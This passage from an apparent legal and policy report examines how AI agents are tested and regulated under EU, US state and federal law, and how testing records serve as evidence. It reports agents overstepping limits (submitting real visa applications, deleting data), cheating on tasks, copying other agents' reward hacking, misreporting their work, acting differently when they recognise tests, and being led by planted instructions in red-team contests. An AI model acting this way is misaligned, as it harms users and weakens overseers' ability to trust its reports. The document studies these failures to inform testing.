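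A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU AI Act. A developer that signs it sends the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time of release, describing the evaluations, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. Under the Code, evaluators should give the model tools like those it will have in real use. This matters for agents because a model that gives harmless answers in a chat window may behave differently once it can open a bank account. Following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard would.

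The household agent's integrator does not have to do any of this unless it also trains or heavily modifies such a model. It should still benefit, because Article 53 separately requires developers to tell firms that build on their models what those models can and cannot do.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

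The statute does not prescribe any particular test, but a developer breaks the law if it skips one it promised in its framework. A developer with a vaguer framework therefore has fewer commitments it can violate. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A wrong dose for one person would fall far below that threshold, however poor the testing.

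California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The likely reason is that the law counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation.

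New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers much the same companies as California's law and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would replace much of it with text modelled on California's. Those records would have helped injured people much more than a published summary does, because their experts could have checked the results.

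### Two FTC cases about missing tests

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so its powers reach ordinary integrators and deployers. It has no special rule on testing AI, but in two cases its lawyers treated missing tests as part of the violation.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters between 2012 and 2020. In a December 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl whom they stopped and searched. According to the complaint, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had not asked its suppliers whether they had, and had not tracked false matches afterwards. One supplier had expressly declined in its contract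 to promise that the product was accurate.

The FTC called Rite Aid's conduct unfair. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. This test is fairly close to the Hand formula, except that the FTC doesn't need an injured claimant. Rite Aid was a deployer, not a developer, so a clinic that gives the household agent to 500 patients without asking the integrator how it tested the agent has reason to worry.

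The settlement order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. If it later uses a similar biometric system, it must assess the risks in writing, test for accuracy, monitor the results and stop if it cannot control the risks to consumers.

The second case was about how DoNotPay advertised its subscription service, which it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had employed no lawyers who could check the chatbot's work. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to tell past subscribers about the settlement. The final order, from early 2025, bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

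If the integrator advertised that the household agent orders medicines "as reliably as a pharmacist", the integrator would need a test comparing the agent with pharmacists. A more modest claim would need less evidence, but the integrator could still face an unfairness charge like the one against Rite Aid.

Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided how much testing the law required. The FTC can also reverse its own orders. In December 2025, it set aside one against Rytr, whose AI tool could write product reviews, because it now considered the complaint legally inadequate and the order a burden on innovation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, had opposed the case from the start, arguing that a tool is not unlawful merely because someone might misuse it. That argument would not help the household agent's integrator much, since the agent could order the wrong tablets without anyone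 misusing it.

### The White House notice on incidents

Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed its models' unintended actions on real websites, the Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair the harm and prevent a repeat. It said, "This notification and remediation process is not optional" (full statement in Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

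The incidents included 20 visa applications that a model submitted to the State Department. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When that form failed to load, the model found the real one.

Officials described the notice as a mandate, but its legal force is doubtful. It did not define an incident, set a deadline in days or name a penalty. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, and such an agreement would not obviously bind a small integrator that never signed it. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that six developers joined the accord and that the administration may let the industry set up its own safety standards body.

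The details are still emerging. Hoefer reports that the Force put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process. NIST and two security agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. Members discussed standards for developers again on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's site, reports that the Force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such limits might encourage firms to report, but they would not stop an injured person from suing.

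### Bills before Congress

No federal statute yet specifies how developers must test an agent. Several bills would change what developers have to prove, but any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers in federal court. Developers would be liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care in design, which the bill defines to include "training, testing, auditing, and fine-tuning". A claimant could therefore sue over careless testing itself, which many state courts do not allow as a separate claim. The claimant would usually still have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. If an agent entered the wrong dose of a drug, for example, a design with a confirmation screen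 would be an obvious candidate.

If a product violated an applicable safety statute or regulation, the court would have to treat it as defective with respect to the risk the rule addressed. Compliance would be evidence in the developer's favour but would not rule out a defect. This provision would have little effect at first, because few safety rules for agents exist.

The bill would also make a developer strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if the developer "exercised all possible care". It counts financial injury as harm, so the household agent's user could claim for the money paid to the fraudster. Contract terms that unreasonably limited liability would be unenforceable. The bill's definition of design covers "unexpected skills or behaviors", so it would be hard for a developer to argue that a surprising action was not part of its product.

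A summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website presents the bill as a way to encourage safety without prescribing how companies develop AI. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have also introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Under the proposed act, a developer's tests for hacking and its response to the results would become central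 evidence.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) explains in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue when agents harm them. A developer could not defeat such a claim by using its testing record to show care, but the record might still be relevant to whether the agent caused the harm.

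A fourth proposal relies on officials instead of claimants. In September 2026, Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models. According to Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The government could also block unsafe models, subject to court challenge, and the bill would override some state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that no text was public by 14 September.

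The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Mollenkamp reports that the draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu says the AI Kill Switch Act would make companies preserve model weights and activity data after certain incidents, which would let experts rerun the version that failed.

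Two bills target agents specifically. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write security standards for them within a year. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would suit the household agent best. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) argues that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", roughly, that it should put the user's interests first. The bill would also direct the FTC to create independent bodies to vet agent vendors. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not settle when an agent's purchase legally binds its user.

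### Should officials or juries decide what is enough?

The best argument for duties set in advance is that outsiders cannot see what happened inside a firm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, says that victims face an "impossible burden" when design and safety choices are known only to a few laboratories. It concludes that developers should be strictly liable. The same argument equally supports a duty to keep records, since a regulator can demand a signed test report without first proving that anyone was negligent.

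Supporters of lawsuits answer that the threat of paying damages already gives companies a reason to test. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc). A jury can also consider a precaution that no rule mentions. For example, the claimant's lawyer in the wrong-dose case will think of a dose-confirmation screen, which someone writing a regulation for agents in general may never think of.

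A statutory duty of care might be no clearer than negligence. Rozen could not determine what the Senate negotiators would count as "reasonable", so their bill might leave the commerce secretary to decide that, as juries do now. The answer could then change with each administration, as it did in the Rytr case. President Trump has also suggested that he would not sign new rules, because he considers existing powers adequate.

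Splitting the work between officials and juries makes more sense than replacing juries. Officials are well placed to require a firm to set limits, run tests and keep the results, because they can check those things without waiting for an accident. Juries are used to deciding whether one more precaution was worth its cost, which depends heavily on the product and the injury. If Congress replaced state negligence law with a duty limited to catastrophic risks, the person who took the wrong tablets would be worse off than under current law.

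### What the rules have in common

The EU and state rules call for firms to assess risks before release, record how they did so, and keep monitoring afterwards. The FTC also expected continued monitoring from Rite Aid. The White House notice covers only what happens after something has gone wrong.

The requirements differ most in who can see the test results. California publishes a summary, the EU limits access to the technical file to the firm and the authorities, and the FTC normally sees the tests only if it investigates. An injured user may therefore have to sue to obtain the full record, even if a regulator already has a copy.

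None of them sets a maximum error rate for an agent. Article 9 comes closest, because it requires a provider to set its own limit before testing. If Article 9 applied to the household agent, an integrator that set a limit of one wrong dose in 1,000 orders before testing would meet the timing requirement, but it would still have to convince the authorities that the limit was appropriate for medicines.

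## How much of an agent's behaviour tests can cover

Suppose the household agent's integrator sets a limit of one wrong dose in 1,000 orders, runs 100,000 mock orders and finds that the agent stays well below the limit. If every run ordered the same tablets from the same mock pharmacy, the integrator has learned very little about how the agent handles anything else. A competitor that spread 100,000 runs over 200 situations, including sold-out medicines, forged invoices and messy photo libraries, would know less about each situation but much more about how its agent behaves across its tasks.

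Coverage is the share of foreseeable failure modes and conditions of use that the tests exercised. Repeating the same tests reveals rarer failures, but only in the situations that testers thought of, so it does not increase coverage. CrowdStrike could have run its 12 automated test cases a million times without exposing the fault, because all 12 left out the same condition.

### Seven failure modes and how to test for them

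| Failure mode | Example for the household agent | A test that exercises it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The user asks for "the usual tablets" and the agent reorders an old prescription | Give vague or incomplete requests in a mock pharmacy and check what the agent bought |
| Exceeded permission | It pays with a saved card that the user never offered | Block the permitted route, leave a stray password within reach and see whether the agent uses it |
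| Planted instructions | Hidden text in an email changes a payee's bank details | Have a red team send hostile emails, invoices and web pages |
| Irreversible action | It deletes the only copy of the family photos | Use a disposable photo library, and check whether the agent asks first and whether the photos can be restored |
| Cheating on the task | Told to shrink the photo library, it turns every picture into a thumbnail | Plant a tempting shortcut that testers can easily detect |
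| False report of success | It says it paid the water bill after the payment failed | Compare the agent's final message with the bank's records |
| Interaction with other agents | It believes a pharmacy's agent that says the user approved a substitute | Run several agents together, including some that are mistaken or dishonest |

One accident can involve several of these. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database exceeded its permissions and did something its user could not undo.

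An ordinary test can record cheating and false reports as successes, so both need special tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) planted shortcuts in a set of command-line tasks so that software could detect whether an agent had taken one. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for instance by editing the test files, and compared three ways of detecting the cheating. A language model judge was very good at spotting clear cases, while hiding some tests from the agents added little.

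AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, which had 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most models did not admit to cheating when asked afterwards.

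Testers should therefore read the logs rather than rely on the agent's own account. This usually works. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the evaluation group METR, includes 25 incidents that involved both overreach and deception, but no agent effectively erased the evidence from its logs.

A firm can decide which failure modes to test for partly from public reports. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents reported by users, of which 17.2% involved destructive actions and 6.6% unauthorised access. It rates 121 of the incidents as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. These reports make it hard to justify not testing for deletion. However, they can't be used to estimate how often a household agent deletes photos, because nobody has verified them and many come from sites popular with programmers.

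A firm can raise its coverage by shortening the list. Suppose the integrator lists the seven failure modes above under four conditions each, such as a slow website or a sold-out product, and tests 14 of the 28 combinations, for a coverage of 50%. If it drops two failure modes that it never tested, its coverage rises to 70% without any new tests. A coverage figure therefore means little unless someone can check the list against outside sources, such as incident reports and the OWASP list of risks.

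### The rule of three

Testers often find no failures at all in a particular situation. How much such a clean result proves depends on the number of runs.

Suppose the agent fails in a share p of tasks, and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. The chance that one run goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n runs all go well is

(1 − p)^n

The next step is to find the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

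(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

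| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 20 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 5 |

So 1,000 clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3,000 in a million tasks. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs. In the earlier cost example, the Hand formula required the extra tests only if the agent got more than 1 dose in 50,000 wrong. The integrator could rule that out with about 150,000 clean mock orders.

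The bound is the highest failure rate that the tests did not rule out, and either side could misuse it in court. A claimant's lawyer might treat it as a forecast and say that a firm with 1,000 clean runs expected 3,000 failures in a million tasks, even though an agent that fails once in a million tasks would almost certainly pass the same 1,000 runs. The firm's lawyer might say, just as wrongly, that the tests found a failure rate of zero.

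A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the integrator would need about 474,000 runs to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. If it fixes the fault, it should restart the count rather than drop only the failed run, because the earlier runs tested the agent as it was before the fix.

The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Cheating is especially easy to miss. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks, and found that 37.1% of the passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of earlier logs from the same benchmark. Some of that difference may come from newer models or different test conditions, and NIST warned that its figures showed only the cheating its tool had detected.

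### 275 million miles

Self-driving cars raised the same problem a decade ago. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Paddock told GlobalSpec that the most any developer had logged at the time was about 1.3 million miles, over several years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove the cars safe before release.

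Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since driven roughly that distance, but only after putting its taxis into service. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles. Passengers and other road users bore the remaining risk while Waymo collected the evidence.

Less serious accidents are common enough to measure much sooner. In an engineers' mailing-list discussion of the study, Peter Bishop estimated that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this was true only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" that human drivers face. For example, a million miles on dry, empty motorways would be little evidence of the crash rate in a rainy city.

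Another researcher objected, in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that carmakers take many precautions when building a car, so they have grounds for confidence before they test it on the road. How much failure-free miles add to that confidence depends on how strong those grounds were. The same applies to agents. If the bank refuses any payment above $200 from the household agent, the integrator doesn't need 300,000 runs to show that the agent will not send a fraudster $5,000 in one payment.

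An integrator also has an advantage over a carmaker because it can run thousands of copies of its agent at once. If a mock order costs ten cents, 300,000 of them cost $30,000. The integrator may therefore be able to afford that many runs, but making them independent and realistic is much harder.

### Why an agent's runs are not independent

Suppose the integrator's 1,000 clean runs cover 20 situations, 50 times each. If the situation alone determines whether the agent fails, the integrator has only 20 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14% rather than 0.3%. In practice, the agent's behaviour also varies randomly between runs, so the repetitions add some information and the right figure lies between the two.

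Copies of an agent share the same model and instructions, so a fault in the model can affect every copy on the same day, whereas two tired pharmacists will usually make different mistakes.

Attackers make the problem worse because they choose which situations the agent faces. They reuse messages that fool the agent and avoid ones they know will fail.

### A month of attacks on 22 models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that shows how quickly determined attackers succeed. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and AISI and several leading developers sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their own rules. They attacked 22 models, whose names they did not know, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools.

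Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. They got agents to commit all 44 kinds of violation. Planted instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. An integrator who tests only what users might type would therefore miss the more dangerous kind of attack.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The models committed 20% to 60% of the violations when given one attack for each, and most committed nearly all of them when given ten. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially those from the same developer. If an integrator uses a second model from the same family to check the first, both will therefore probably miss some of the same attacks.

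Newer models may be much harder to break. In Gray Swan's competition of November 2026, attackers broke the most resistant model in only 0.3% of attempts, although the two competitions may not be directly comparable. But at that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding within 231 attempts, and software can send that many emails in minutes. A success rate per attempt is therefore of limited use unless the integrator also limits how often someone can try.

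### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes test scenarios in 11 environments. Testers run each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%.

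The results are imprecise because the test has only 25 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance could therefore explain a small difference between two models, but not plausibly the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. An integrator that chose a model near the bottom of the table would need a good reason, such as controls that make the cheating harmless.

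These percentages also do not predict how often the household agent will cheat. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to give agents a chance to cheat, and most real errands may not offer one. Gray Swan also tests models in its own environments, without the integrator's instructions and safeguards.

A good score on one benchmark is weak evidence about other failure modes. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of planted instructions but did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models on cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but an integrator then has more difficulty judging whether the scenarios resemble its own product. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself.

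### Cheating that spreads between agents

Testers usually examine one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that suggest how much this can miss. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

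OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put copies of it in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats then cheated themselves. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread considerably.

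The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so an integrator should not rely on a developer's reputation.

The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they do not show that household agents will corrupt one another. They still give an integrator a reason to test agents together if its product lets them share information. Suppose one copy of the household agent discovers that a pharmacy's website accepts an expired prescription if the agent changes the date, and saves this trick in a memory that all copies can read. Tests that start each agent with an empty memory would not reveal whether other copies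 would use the trick.

### What developers publish about their tests

Few firms publish enough for outsiders to judge how much their tests cover. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Overall, 135 of the 240 entries across eight categories of safety information were empty.

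Only four of the agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers often relied on tests of the underlying model. Those tests leave out the agent's tools, memory and permissions, which cause many of its failures.

A firm with an empty entry may have tested thoroughly and published nothing. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and gave companies four weeks to correct it, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. When firms don't publish their testing, either side in a lawsuit will find it hard to prove what is customary in the industry, at least until firms have to hand over their records.

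### When a model recognises the test

Models can often tell that they are in a test. Unrealistic details could reveal it, such as a mock pharmacy that stocks only three products, delivers to "1 Test Street" and never has another customer. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, published by the think tank IAPS, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. A tester who searched the logs for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases.

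If the agent behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, a clean result is weaker evidence of how it will behave for customers. Suppose it recognises the mock pharmacy as a test in 800 of 1,000 clean runs and is always careful in those. Only the other 200 runs are evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. The integrator usually cannot tell which 200 they were. If the agent recognised every test, the clean runs would provide almost no evidence about its behaviour outside tests.

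Recognising a test can also make an agent look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well models detect tests, warns that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences. A firm sued over an alarming test result might make that argument, but it would need evidence that the agent behaves better in real use.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues which found that behaviour changes little when a reasoning model says it is being tested. But it mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments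 on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of recognition was measured.

Building tests from real tasks is a partial remedy. OpenAI used more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks in a simulation to compare GPT-6 Astra with another of its models, though it still lists recognition among the limitations of its evaluations. The household agent's integrator could build similar tests from real orders in a staged release, after removing personal details. It could also compare the agent's error rate in tests with its rate among the first users. If the agent makes far more errors for those users, the earlier clean runs deserve little weight.

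### How a testing record ages

A test result applies to one version of an agent in one environment. The developer may replace the model, the integrator may rewrite the instructions, and pharmacies may redesign their websites. Attackers also learn new methods of attack, so even an unchanged agent may become less safe.

Small changes to an agent's instructions can have large effects on its behaviour. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Agents working in teams without that sentence in their instructions cheated in 4 of 68 cases when they had no earlier work to copy. An integrator that added a similar sentence after testing its agent might make the agent much less honest without realising it.

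An agent's behaviour also depends on the software around its model. On a benchmark run by the ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The benchmark measures ability, not safety, but the difference in scores shows why a developer's tests of a model cannot replace an integrator's tests of the finished agent.

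The number of situations to test grows faster than the number of tools, because each new tool can interact with all the existing ones. An agent with access to a pharmacy, a bank and a photo library has three pairs of tools that might interact badly. If the integrator adds email, there are six pairs, and strangers can now send the agent instructions. The old tests may still be valid for the old tools, but they don't cover a pharmacy order that begins with a forged email.

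Some agents change without any update. The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term "mis-evolution" for agents whose behaviour gets worse as they develop in use. After a year, an agent that remembers its user's corrections may behave differently from the one the integrator tested.

A firm cannot repeat 300,000 runs every time it changes a sentence, but it can decide before release which changes require which tests. For example, changing the payment button's colour might require no tests, while switching models or adding access to email would require the full set. Without such a rule, the integrator would have to explain why it kept relying on old results after changing the product.

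### Gaps the firm knew about and gaps nobody looked for

Every testing record has gaps, so a gap alone does not prove negligence. Suppose two integrators never tested their agents on a slow pharmacy website, and both agents order a double dose because the site is slow. One integrator had never listed the risks its agent might face. The other had listed slow websites as a risk, but judged the problem rare, noted that users confirm every dose, and spent the money on testing how its agent handled forged invoices.

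Under the objective standard of negligence, both firms might win, because a reasonable firm might also have skipped the test. But the first can show the jury what it weighed and why. The second has to construct a justification after the accident, and it can't use its failure to think about the risk as a defence, because constructive knowledge treats it as knowing what it should have known. Justifying the gap will be harder the more obvious it was. For example, few jurors would believe that a firm selling an agent that reads email never thought of fraudulent messages.

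Recording the reason for a gap in testing protects a firm only if the reason is good and still applies. If the first integrator had written that there was no time before the launch, it would be worse off than the second, because the note would prove that it knew of the risk and ignored it. Good reasons can also stop applying, as AISI's reasons for allowing open internet access did when models improved. The first integrator's reason would stop applying if it later removed the confirmation screen.

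The distinction helps much less in an EU product liability claim, where notes about a test the integrator decided to skip would help prove that the fault was discoverable.

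## The testing record as evidence for and against its author

The integrator's notes on slow pharmacy websites affect a case only if the judge or jury sees them. The integrator will produce the notes itself if they make it look careful, but the claimant will need a way to get them if they make it look reckless.

### How an American claimant gets the record

Someone suing over the household agent's wrong dose may start with only a box of tablets and an order confirmation. Once the lawsuit is under way, each side can demand documents from the other, a process called discovery. Federal courts allow requests for anything relevant and proportionate to the case unless a legal privilege protects it, and state rules are broadly similar. The integrator might have to hand over its test logs, error-rate spreadsheets and the chat messages in which engineers argued about the launch date. A judge can order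 the claimant's lawyers to keep trade secrets confidential, but such an order rarely keeps the documents out of the case.

A firm that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant files. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal judge may tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the firm. The consequences are milder if the firm loses them through carelessness.

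At trial, the claimant can use the record more easily than the firm can. A firm's own statements are generally admissible against it, so the jury can read a message in which an engineer wrote that the agent confuses 5 mg and 10 mg tablets. When the firm offers the record to prove that a test went well, the record is hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. The firm then needs an exception, usually the one for business records that someone with knowledge made at about the time of the events, as a regular practice.

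In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway offered a train driver's account of a crossing accident as evidence. The US Supreme Court refused to treat it as a business record because the railway collected such accounts mainly for lawsuits. A log that the integrator keeps for every test run should qualify as a business record, but a summary that a manager writes after the first complaint probably would not.

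### Red-team reports and legal privilege

A firm might have its lawyers commission the red team, hoping to keep the results out of discovery. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The work-product rule protects documents prepared because someone expects a lawsuit, although the other side can sometimes get them by showing a substantial need. Neither protects the underlying facts. If a forged invoice fooled the agent, the claimant can question the tester about it under oath, even if the tester's memo to the lawyers stays private.

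No reported decision seems to deal with a red-team report on an AI agent. The nearest guidance comes from data-breach cases. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm had the security company Mandiant investigate. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, because Mandiant already had a contract to do the same kind of work and the bank could not show that the report would have been much different without the lawsuits. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

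A red-team report from before release has an even weaker claim to protection, because the firm needs it to decide whether the product is ready. A firm also cannot show the jury the favourable parts of a privileged report and withhold the rest, so an integrator that withholds its red-team results as privileged probably can't use them to prove that it was careful. A firm is better off keeping test results in its ordinary files and legal advice in separate ones. After its 2013 data breach, the retailer Target similarly ran one investigation for the business and another for its lawyers, and a court protected most of the second.

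### Fixes made after an accident

Suppose the integrator adds a dose-confirmation screen a week after the user falls ill. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the user cannot cite the new screen to prove negligence or a defect, because firms might otherwise hesitate to make their products safer. The user can cite it for other purposes, such as rebutting the integrator's claim that such a screen was not feasible.

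The rule excludes only evidence of changes made after the claimant's own injury. If a second user takes a wrong dose in July because the June update never reached their phone, that user can tell the jury about the screen. States have their own versions of the rule, and in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's highest court held that the state's version did not apply to strict liability claims.

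Many courts that exclude a later fix as proof of fault still admit the investigation that led to it. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of tests that the manufacturer ran after a crash. OpenAI's improved monitoring after the Hugging Face intrusion is probably inadmissible to prove fault where this rule applies. But the rule probably does not protect OpenAI's published statement that early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

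### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

Most continental European legal systems have no developed equivalent of American discovery, as Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2024) points out. Article 9 of the European Union's new product liability directive gives claimants a narrower form of discovery. The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

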